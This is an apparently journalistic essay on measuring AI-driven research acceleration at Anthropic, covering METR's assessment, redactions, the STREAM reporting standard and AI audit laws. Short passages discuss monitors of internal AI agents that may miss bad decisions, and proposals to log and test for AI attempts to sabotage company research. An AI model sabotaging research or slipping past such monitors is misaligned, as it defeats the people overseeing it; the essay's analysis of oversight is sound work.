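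Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little prompting) and how it divides its computing power. Five days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. To coordinate a slowdown, companies would need to calculate their figures in the same way. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reported that Anthropic described its methods so that other developers could use them. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures from inside the company. It expects its own numbers to shift if the industry agrees to slow down.

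### Claude's share of the research

Anthropic calls its R&D Automation Index a prototype. Its scale, from AL0 to AL5, comes from Epoch AI. At AL3, one level below AL4 ("leads"), AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL5, AI would find a problem, decide what work was needed, build and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

Mint reported that in August more than 90% of the measured work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Subtracting the 26% at AL4 leaves roughly two thirds at AL3, so the usual arrangement was still a person directing Claude closely. Readers would be unlikely to guess this from a headline about Claude leading.

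A percentage of "work" also depends on whether work is measured in tasks or hours. Suppose a company completes 100 research tasks and AI leads 26 of them. If those 26 would each take a person two hours and the other 74 would each take ten, AI leads 26% of the tasks but only 7% of the hours. If the lengths are swapped, AI leads 64% of the hours. The percentage also depends on which records are used, because a researcher who solves a problem on a whiteboard may leave no trace in Slack or other internal documents, while an agent usually leaves a log.

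Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. If the models wrongly rated one in eight of the tasks below AL4 as AL4, a true share of 15% would appear as 26%.

But the same rater making the same mistake in February would have reported at least 12%, and the index was below 1% then. A constant bias therefore can't explain much of the August figure. A growing bias is harder to rule out, because a rater is most likely to wrongly count tasks that fall just below the threshold, where Claude already does large portions of the work. There were probably many more of those tasks in August than in February. The evidence that Claude's role grew sharply is stronger than the evidence for the 26% figure.

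### One alarm rate, many explanations

In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time. Monitoring software checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. Over the month, it analysed more than 1 billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000.

A reader could take that as a sign that the agents hardly ever misbehave. The monitor's coverage is complete, but the block rate depends on how often agents make bad decisions, how many of those the monitor catches and how often it blocks something harmless:

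blocked = bad decisions × share caught + harmless decisions × false-alarm rate

One in 47,000 is about 21 per million. Each row below produces that rate.

| Bad decisions per million | Share caught | False alarms per million | Blocked per million | Bad decisions missed per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 100% | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| 210 | 10% | 0 | 21 | 189 |
| 60 | 10% | 15 | 21 | 54 |
| 1 | 100% | 20 | 21 | 0 |

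Over 1 billion decisions, the second row means 189,000 bad decisions that nobody stopped, and the last row means none. A fall in the block rate would be as hard to interpret as a fall in detected cheating.

Anthropic could narrow the possibilities by reading a sample of the decisions that the monitor let through, but bad ones are rare even in the second row. A reviewer would have to read about 16,000 random decisions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one. Planting known bad actions among the agents' work takes much less work. A few dozen attempts would be enough to distinguish a monitor that catches everything from one that catches a tenth, at least for the kinds of action that the testers thought to plant.

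A second system reads transcripts of the agents' activity afterwards, partly to find problems that build up gradually across several agents. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, one or two in every thousand, for more automated review. People then see about 50 of the highest-priority cases, or one flagged transcript in 2,000, so the process relies on software to rank the right ones highest. The number 50 is also hard to interpret. If it stayed the same while the number of agents doubled, the agents might have improved, or the reviewers might have had no time for more.

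### Computing power for safety

Anthropic's third measurement covers one week in July. About 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development went to safety work. The share was about 12% for research driven by AI. Anthropic considers both estimates conservative and notes that computing power is an imperfect measure of safety investment because some safety research depends more on human expertise.

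The share can change depending on which week is measured. Suppose safety work uses 6 units out of 100 one week, and total use falls to 60 the next week because a large training run ends. Safety's share rises from 6% to 10% although the safety teams are doing the same work. A figure for a whole year would smooth this out.

Wheatley quotes Anthropic as saying it included the measurement because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Total compute is easier to verify than the share used for safety, because an inspector can count chips and hours, but someone has to decide which jobs count as safety. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so two companies could classify the same job differently in good faith.

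Ghaffary, who had changed "leads" to "drives", also changed the meaning of the two percentages by writing that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring". This combines two shares with different denominators into one range, and replaces safety work in general with monitoring, which is only one part of it.

### The staff survey in the February risk report

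METR had checked Anthropic's claims about automated research before. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic based this argument partly on a survey of staff about their use of the model. In May, METR concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk.

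METR objected to the survey's small sample, Anthropic's framing of it and its coarse answer options. If none of 20 employees surveyed reports something, the true share among all employees could still be about 14%. METR also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. A larger sample doesn't fix that problem, because if most people misjudge their own speed in the same direction, surveying 2,000 of them reduces the random error but leaves the shared bias.

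METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative, though someone who leaves a question blank may just be unsure or short of time. In a small survey, counting one response this way can noticeably change the result, and an outsider who saw only the summary could not have spotted the problem. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the risk report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public, including the survey, internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

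METR's most important criticism was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do the research alone. A company whose models can't replace its researchers might still use them to halve the time it takes to develop the next, more dangerous model.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's original evidence. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and reviewed both versions, but it recommended that readers read its review of the original. It also asked Anthropic for larger surveys with finer answer options, and for other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

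### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

The November assessment directly addressed partial acceleration. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR is a non-profit funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. An unwelcome conclusion therefore would not have lost METR a fee, but METR still needed Anthropic's cooperation.

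METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more than the survey summary in February's report. According to the list of sources quoted in thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, records of code changes, staff surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

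METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. At those rates, a year of work would produce as much progress as just under 16 months or three years did before.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which showed that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The index's arbitrary zero and unit don't affect this ratio, because they cancel out when one rate is divided by another. But the ratio does depend on whether a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down, which the index's formula assumes.

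The estimated speed-up also depends on the period chosen for comparison. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's warnings that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement. If a normal year's gain were 18 points instead of 15, the same 28.5 points would be a speed-up of about 1.6. METR's overall range is wider than the benchmark's confidence interval, presumably because the interval can't account for doubts like these.

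METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes hiring, new data or a research breakthrough as explanations that could have started the speed-up but not kept it going. Working out what caused the speed-up is much harder than measuring it, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed over the same year without Claude. The public also has less evidence for the 80% than for the 1.9, since Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%.

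METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. It found none likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its view of them several times as it got more information, and it was not confident in the result.

### "Twice as fast"

Much of the press reported METR's range as a single figure from its middle. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an agency story, opened by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* listed "Pace of progress has doubled" as a takeaway. Infobae put double speed in its headline but gave the range from 1.3 to 3 a few sentences later. "Twice" is a fair summary of METR's best guess, and METR wrote that the company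 had made roughly two years of historical progress in one. But the width of the range matters to anyone deciding what to do, because a speed-up of 1.3 could easily come from ordinary variation in a company's fortunes, while one of 3 would leave regulators very little time.

Rodriguez also gave the range, but the heading, "AI is now building AI twice as fast", changed what had doubled. METR estimated how fast the models improve, and staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly as an assistant. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

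### Why staff reported a twelvefold gain

Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The Indian Express reported the figure as an average, and Infobae as a maximum. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers.

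People can be badly wrong about their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, described in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. Afterwards they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. The slowdown is out of date because the tools were from early 2025, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

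Even an honest and accurate answer about how much AI helps can mislead, because the question could refer to time saved or value created. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much time they saved. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week without it. The gain in value may be much smaller than the time saved, because the researcher might never have thought the dashboard worth a week of work.

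*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, tries to clarify what an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain means. On the strictest reading, it means Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI altogether if every technical employee could work four times as fast, in meetings as well as at a computer. The post considers a gain of that size very unlikely.

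A large gain on some tasks can also coexist with a modest gain for the company. If AI makes a fraction a of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a / s)

Suppose a is 55%, and the rest is time spent waiting for experiments, arguing about results and deciding what to try next. If AI makes its part of the work 6 times faster, the overall speed-up is 1.85, and if it makes that part 12 times faster, the overall speed-up is only 2.02. Staff could therefore accurately report that their gains from AI had doubled, even though the company's pace had risen by less than a tenth. Real research is less orderly, but the formula shows why METR could find the staff's answers compatible with a doubling of the pace.

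### A threshold at two

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic has set a threshold at 2. Rodriguez describes it as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In its August risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point, and it invited METR to examine the claim.

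Later estimates came closer to the line. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the model's tests, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7, and METR's figure was 1.9. The first number is a minimum, and METR's is higher than the second because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released, so the three don't show the pace rising from one document to the next.

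METR's interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is between 35% and 55%. The benchmark data therefore can't show whether Anthropic is above or below that threshold. The August statement may still have been right when the company made it, because two of the unreleased models that METR examined finished training later.

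Whether the threshold has been crossed also depends on whether it counts every cause of faster progress or only AI. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, all causes together reach the threshold of two years of progress in one, but AI alone accounts for a speed-up of about 1.8 times, which falls just short. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote after reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. A reader who counts only AI's contribution could accept every number in the assessment and still disagree with her.

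### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". Under their agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR could also publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

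This arrangement is better than ordinary selective reporting, in which readers may not know that anything is missing. Anthropic could hide the evidence but not the conclusion, and METR had little reason to flatter Anthropic. But readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal, because outsiders can't repeat the analysis or find errors in the parts Anthropic removed.

According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. METR's own team disagreed on some points. This account is more cautious than thezvi's reading, which is that METR implies the hidden evidence is stronger than the published part. Readers who become more confident because of evidence they haven't seen are assuming more certainty than METR claimed.

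Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy on dangerous capabilities, defended the redactions the same day in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what was driving the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice but said it was still weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

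The second reason is serious, because if a particular use of AI had doubled Anthropic's pace, publishing the method could help every competitor do the same. The reason applies much less to measurements of results. *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports OpenAI's internal figures on how well the company's successive models predict text. OpenAI acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, but judged that shared safety measures were more urgent. The figures show the results of OpenAI's training without explaining how it achieved them. They also depend on test data that OpenAI chose, so outsiders can follow the trend but can't easily verify it.

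Commercial sensitivity is harder for readers to weigh, because it can justify withholding almost anything. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and evidence about its pace could affect the price. Neither fact shows that Anthropic removed anything improperly. Evidence that isn't published could still be shown to people who don't build AI. Along these lines, thezvi supports the writer Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

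McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, although it was "hard to say exactly how much". He promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood against its policy. To resolve the disagreement about the threshold, Anthropic would have to state in that analysis which years it uses as the baseline and whether it counts all of the acceleration or only the part AI caused.

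## The verification and context a published AI metric needs

If Anthropic states its baseline, readers will know what its speed-up figure means, but not whether the records behind it are accurate or what a regulator could safely decide based on the figure. Readers who get a good answer to one of these questions can miss a problem with another.

Suppose a developer announces that its coding agent fixes 70% of the bugs that customers report. An auditor checks the log and confirms that the agent closed 700 of 1,000 tickets, but the software also closes a ticket if the customer doesn't reply within two days. When a researcher calls 100 of the customers with closed tickets, only 60 say the bug is gone. The agent therefore fixed about 42% of the bugs (60% of 70%), and the 70% figure measured closed tickets rather than fixes. Even with the correct label, a bank with thirty-year-old software couldn't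 use the figure to predict its own results, because most customers in the log run new websites.

Verification means that someone independent checks whether a published figure follows from accurate data and the stated method. That check would have caught a miscount in the log, but only the telephone calls exposed the bad label. Whether people can use a figure correctly has to be tested on readers, as researchers have done with health report cards. An audit that covers only accuracy can make things worse, because readers who see "audited" next to "fixes 70% of bugs" will assume that the auditor checked the whole claim.

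### Verifying a figure step by step

If a developer plans to publish the share of its research tasks that AI led, verification should start before anyone calculates that share. The developer first writes down what counts as a task, what "led" means, which records it will use and which month they cover. It then gives a dated copy to an outsider, so that nobody can change the definition after seeing the result. The outsider needs to see only that document. If the developer worries that the definition reveals its research plans, it can keep the text private and publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that stops matching the document if anyone edits it.

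The developer also has to keep a log of failed and abandoned tasks, in a form that staff can't quietly change. To check that nothing is missing, the verifier compares the log with data that the research team doesn't control, such as bills for computing power. If a thousand hours of chip use have no matching entry, the developer has to explain why. The verifier needs access to billing data and sometimes to employees' messages, so staff may object on privacy grounds. A complete log of a company's research would also be a target for theft. Replacing names with codes and keeping the log on the company's premises reduce both risks.

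With the log secured, the verifier can re-rate a sample of raw cases. Suppose the company's software rated 2,600 of 10,000 tasks, or 26%, as led by AI. The verifier draws 200 of those at random and 200 of the other 7,400, and experts rate all 400 without seeing the original ratings. They confirm 170 of the 200 that the software had counted as led by AI. Among the 200 that it hadn't counted, they find 10 that AI did lead. The corrected share is:

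0.26 × (170 / 200) + 0.74 × (10 / 200) = 0.221 + 0.037 ≈ 26%

The 95% interval is about 23% to 28%. The headline figure is still about right even though 15% of the "led" ratings were wrong, because mistakes in the other direction nearly cancel them out. A verifier who had re-rated only the tasks the company counted would have put the share at 22%.

The experts must also agree with each other. If two of them each rate 26% of tasks as led by AI, their ratings will match on about 61.5% of tasks by chance alone (0.26² + 0.74²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, counts only agreement beyond chance. If the ratings match on 80% of tasks, kappa is (0.80 − 0.615) / (1 − 0.615), or about 0.48, which is only moderate. Re-rating requires access to the raw work, including code and research results, and the objection about trade secrets is strongest here. The company can have the experts read the work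 on its premises and take nothing away, but they need to be able to take notes while they compare 400 cases.

A verifier can check a capability score directly by rerunning the test. This requires the same model version, test harness and questions, and testing for dangerous capabilities may also require a version of the model without safeguards. The developer won't want that version to leave its computers, and the owner of a private test won't want to hand over the questions. Both can load their material onto an isolated machine from which neither can copy anything. A rerun reveals mistakes in how the test was run or marked, but it repeats any faults in the questions.

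Checking for omitted results requires the widest access. The verifier has to use computing records to compile a list of every test run on the model and its variants, instead of accepting the developer's own list. If the developer objects that this would expose unreleased products and failed ideas, the verifier can keep those confidential and still publish the essential fact, for example that the company ran 20 benchmarks and reported the 6 on which its model won.

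Finally, the verifier publishes a signed opinion that describes what it checked, what it couldn't see and what it concluded. The verifier needs no further access for this, but it needs the right to publish an unwelcome conclusion. A developer can reasonably ask to read the opinion first and remove specific secrets, but it shouldn't be able to change the conclusion. Anthropic couldn't do so under its agreement with METR.

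### Who appoints the verifier

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of large AI developers, and it lets each developer choose and pay its own auditor. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. That rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor may still hope to be rehired the next year.

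*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, provides experimental evidence that this matters. It describes a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed how factories obtained their pollution audits. Factories usually hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. The trial randomly assigned auditors to other factories. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that someone might recheck their readings. They reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

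Illinois could copy the central pool fairly easily, because it will already charge large developers a shared fee for administering the law. Finding enough auditors would be harder. Latham & Watkins expects few qualified candidates at first, since traditional auditors may know too little about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Random assignment doesn't achieve much if only three firms are available and two have worked for the developer.

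### What readers should learn about redactions

Some details should stay secret no matter how good the verifier is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a workable rule for tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The developer leaves the hazardous details out of its public report and gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute. The developer then includes that body's statement about the details in the report.

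McCaslin and colleagues also give an example of a helpful redaction. In their sample answer about modifying a pathogen, they label the two longest gaps with what was removed and roughly how much, such as four steps of a protocol in about 600 words. Readers can see how much detail the model gave without learning how to modify the pathogen.

A published figure with redacted evidence needs a similar note. The note should give the reason for each redaction, because security may justify hiding a pathogen's name but rarely justifies hiding a sample size. It should also name who made the decision and who saw the full version. Its most useful part would be the verifier's statement of whether the published evidence alone supports the conclusion and whether any of the hidden evidence counts against it.

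### STREAM, item by item

STREAM is a standard for what an AI developer should report about a test. It doesn't cover how to run the test. Its lead authors work mainly at organisations that evaluate AI or study its governance, and they consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version has 28 items in six groups.

| Group | What the developer's report has to give |
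|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 items) | The capability and threat that the test concerns; the scores that would show a dangerous capability to be present or absent; an example question and answer |
| Construction and grading (9) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; who wrote the answer key and how they checked it. For human graders: who they were, how they graded and how far they agreed. For software graders: which model, what instructions it had and whether anyone compared its grades with others |
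| Elicitation (3) | The exact model version; the safeguards that were active; the prompts, tools and budget used to draw out the model's abilities |
| Performance (3) | The average or best score; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline (5) | If people took the test: who they were, how they scored and what time, tools and incentives they had. If not: the reason, and another point of comparison |
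| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and the evidence for it; results that would have changed it; a forecast for the near future; how long staff had to consider the results before release; any notable disagreements |

A test doesn't normally have to meet all 28 items, because some are alternatives to each other. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline has to meet 20.

Each item has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a fuller one, worth a whole point. For model versions, for example, the developer must at least state whether it tested the version it released. If it tested only earlier or alternative versions, full credit also requires an estimate of how their capabilities differ from the released version's. For sample size, a developer that used only some of a test's questions must explain how it chose them.

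The item on ruling capabilities in or out requires more than a score. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems, on which science undergraduates average 60%. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert skill, since the test is much easier than real laboratory work. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, so more testing is needed. The report must also state whether the developer chose the 60% threshold before or after seeing the results.

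Another of their invented examples shows why the elicitation and performance items matter. A model averages 47.3% under standard conditions, with a best run of 68.8%. With better supporting software, a larger budget and the best of five answers, its average rises to 63.7%. Reporting only the 47.3% would be accurate, but a government worried about a determined attacker needs the higher figures.

The items on interpretation are the least common in ordinary scientific reporting. Safety staff who get the results a day before release have no time to act on them, and McCaslin and colleagues cite past releases where teams had only hours or days. The item on disagreements lets readers see whether some team members, say three of eight, thought the risk was higher than the official rating.

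McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every item in STREAM. They also say that STREAM rates only the reporting. A developer could run a badly flawed test, describe it perfectly and get full marks. If companies advertised their STREAM scores, many readers would take a high score to mean the model is safe, so the standard works better as a checklist than as a headline metric. STREAM also covers only benchmarks. Studies that measure how much AI helps people carry out a task need to report further details, such as how closely a harmless substitute resembles the dangerous agent it replaces.

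### Definitions for figures about automated research

STREAM doesn't cover figures about how a company works, such as the share of research that AI leads. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for that purpose, with advice on how to define each one and who should see it. Their simplest formula is for capital share:

capital share = computing costs for research / total research spending × 100

A rise in computing's share of a company's spending could mean that AI is replacing researchers, but it has other possible causes. Suppose a company spends $600 million on computing and $400 million on everything else, so computing's share is 60%. If the price of computing rises by a fifth and nothing else changes, the share becomes $720 million out of $1,120 million, or 64%. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the share together with a breakdown of how the company uses its computing power,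 which would show whether more of that power went to AI agents doing research.

A count of AI researchers should exclude people who build products on top of existing models, as well as legal and marketing staff. A figure for defects in AI-written work should come from a random sample of code changes and analyses, with results reported separately by severity and amount of human review. Without the breakdown by review, a company that reviewed less would find fewer defects and appear to have improved.

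For incidents where AI tried to subvert the company's research, they want a record of what the AI attempted, on which task, how staff found out, and how much damage it did or could have done. They also want the record to include whether the AI seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. Because the count leaves out undetected incidents, they also suggest an experiment in which testers tell an AI to attempt sabotage and record how often the company's oversight catches it.

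Much of this data would be commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report some of it, such as computing use and AI's role in major decisions, confidentially to governments, perhaps for publication only as industry-wide totals. Totals protect individual companies, but they can hide one dangerous company among several careful ones, so officials would still need the separate figures.

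Chan and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may struggle to verify figures that companies collect about themselves, and that differences in method could make comparisons misleading. They recommend standard protocols and suggest paying outside organisations to run the staff surveys. They also note that a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company selling coding tools has an incentive to overstate it, so a verifier can't assume that companies' figures will always err in the same direction.

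### What should accompany a figure

The full STREAM list belongs in a technical report. A figure quoted in news stories and sales presentations needs a much shorter list, limited to facts that could change the number or a decision based on it. Each item below would have prevented a real misreading.

| What to state | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Readers credit Llama 4's second place to a model that ranked 32nd |
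| Harness | GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% appears next to a rival score from stricter conditions |
| Sample | A 59.4% fault rate among suspect problems passes for the rate in the whole benchmark |
| Interval | Five hours sounds precise when the data allow anything from two hours to twenty |
| Exclusions | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is 11 hours or 71, depending on how METR treats cheating |
| Changes of method | An index falls from 73 to 50 though no model has got worse |
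| Funder | Readers don't know that OpenAI paid for a test of its own models |
| Unsupported uses | A manager plans redundancies from a chart about software tasks |

The refusal test described earlier could produce the headline "New chatbot is 98% safe". A statement that meets the list might read:

> In March, version 3.1 of the chatbot refused 490 of 500 harmful requests (98%, with a 95% interval of 96% to 99%). It was tested with its normal safeguards and one attempt per request. The developer's staff wrote the requests, all in English and each contained in a single message, and the developer paid for the test. Because 80 of the requests have been replaced since last year, this result isn't comparable with last year's. It also doesn't measure the chance that the chatbot is safe in use.

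Few newspapers would print all that under a headline, and many people would not read it, so the headline has to be true by itself. "Chatbot refuses 490 of 500 harmful test requests" is nearly as short as the original and is a much narrower claim.

### Financial audit and statistics regulation

Companies have long hired outsiders to check numbers that investors rely on. A financial auditor starts from accounting standards, written by others, that define terms such as revenue and profit. The auditor decides how large an error must be to matter to investors, tests samples of transactions against invoices and bank records, and gives an opinion. A clean opinion means the auditor considers the accounts fair in all material respects. The auditor can also object to particular items, reject the accounts as a whole or decline to give an opinion for lack of evidence.

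The company still pays its auditor, and the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 showed the danger of that arrangement. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million for auditing the company and $27 million for other work. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor, banned auditors from selling many other services to the same client, and created a public board to inspect audit firms. AI auditing could adopt all three measures. It can't yet copy the accounting standards, because the AI industry has no agreed definition of "led by AI" or even of a harmful reply.

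A clean audit doesn't show whether the shares are worth buying or stop an executive from misusing an accurate number in a speech. Britain has a separate institution to deal with the misuse of official figures, the UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament rather than ministers. Through its regulatory arm, the Office for Statistics Regulation, it judges official statistics against a published code covering trustworthiness, quality and value. Anyone can complain to it about a minister's use of a figure, and it often replies with a public letter.

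In spring 2020, for example, the UK government promised 100,000 coronavirus tests a day by the end of April, then announced about 122,000 for the last day of the month. About 40,000 of these were kits it had counted when it posted them, whether or not anyone used them. In June the chair of the UK Statistics Authority, David Norgrove, wrote to the health secretary that the aim seemed to be to show as many tests as possible, "even at the expense of understanding". A financial auditor might have approved the same figure if the dispatch records were in order.

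The UK Statistics Authority can't fine a minister or order a correction. Its public letters about misused statistics work because journalists and opposition politicians quote them, and ministers have to answer. An AI regulator that could only criticize publicly would have less effect on a company whose customers don't follow the news about it, though investors might notice. The British model is useful because it covers what people say about a figure after publication, which AI auditing proposals mostly ignore.

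### What current rules require

Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires the most detailed audits so far. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028 they must publish a safety framework. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the framework has to explain how they set danger thresholds and use outside evaluators. Developers must also hire an auditor every year to assess whether they have substantially complied with the law.

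The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The report must cover the audit's methods, the information reviewed, any material deviations from the law, and the auditors' conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. But the developer can restrict note-taking and copying, which could make it impractical to re-rate a large sample.

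Lawyers have given different accounts of how much the state will see. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that officials receive full audit reports, while the law firms Latham & Watkins and Wilson Sonsini describe redacted ones. If officials get only the redacted copy, no public body will routinely see the evidence that the company removed. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a model covered by the law, plus five years.

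A start-up coalition told legislators that audits would be an expensive burden for companies with few or no lawyers, as Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reported, but such companies are far below the revenue threshold. TechNet, an industry group, identified a real weakness when it complained in CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The sponsor replied that capable audit firms exist, but two competent firms could still reach different verdicts on the same company.

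The law's biggest gap is that it doesn't cover most of the figures that reach the public. It concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. From 2027 it also bans material misstatements about such risk or about compliance with the framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An exaggerated coding score or productivity gain would normally fall outside the law.

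| Arrangement | Outside check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit of compliance from 2028 | Ordinary capability and productivity claims |
| California AB 1405 | A public register of AI auditors | Doesn't oblige developers to hire one |
| EU AI Act | Regulators can demand documents and test models themselves | Most of the evidence stays confidential |
| White House accord | An external auditor | Voluntary, with no legal force |
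| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the company | Depends on each company's promise |

The bill AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency that takes reports of misconduct. This would help a buyer identify who had checked a figure. Latham & Watkins' comparison of state laws lists no audit duty in California's or New York's existing law on the most powerful models.

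The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their testing and give the documentation to the AI Office on request. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also evaluate them with standardised methods, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but the act doesn't require them to report an uncertainty interval or identify the test harness alongside an advertised score.

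The leaders of six technology companies signed the White House accord with President Trump in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, much as American company law does for accounts, but nobody can enforce it in court. Earlier that month Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI had pledged to do the same. Evaluators with daily access could inspect raw records and omitted results better than an auditor who visits once a year. Their value to the public will depend on whether they can publish their findings without the company's approval.

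## Whether publishing headline numbers does more good than harm

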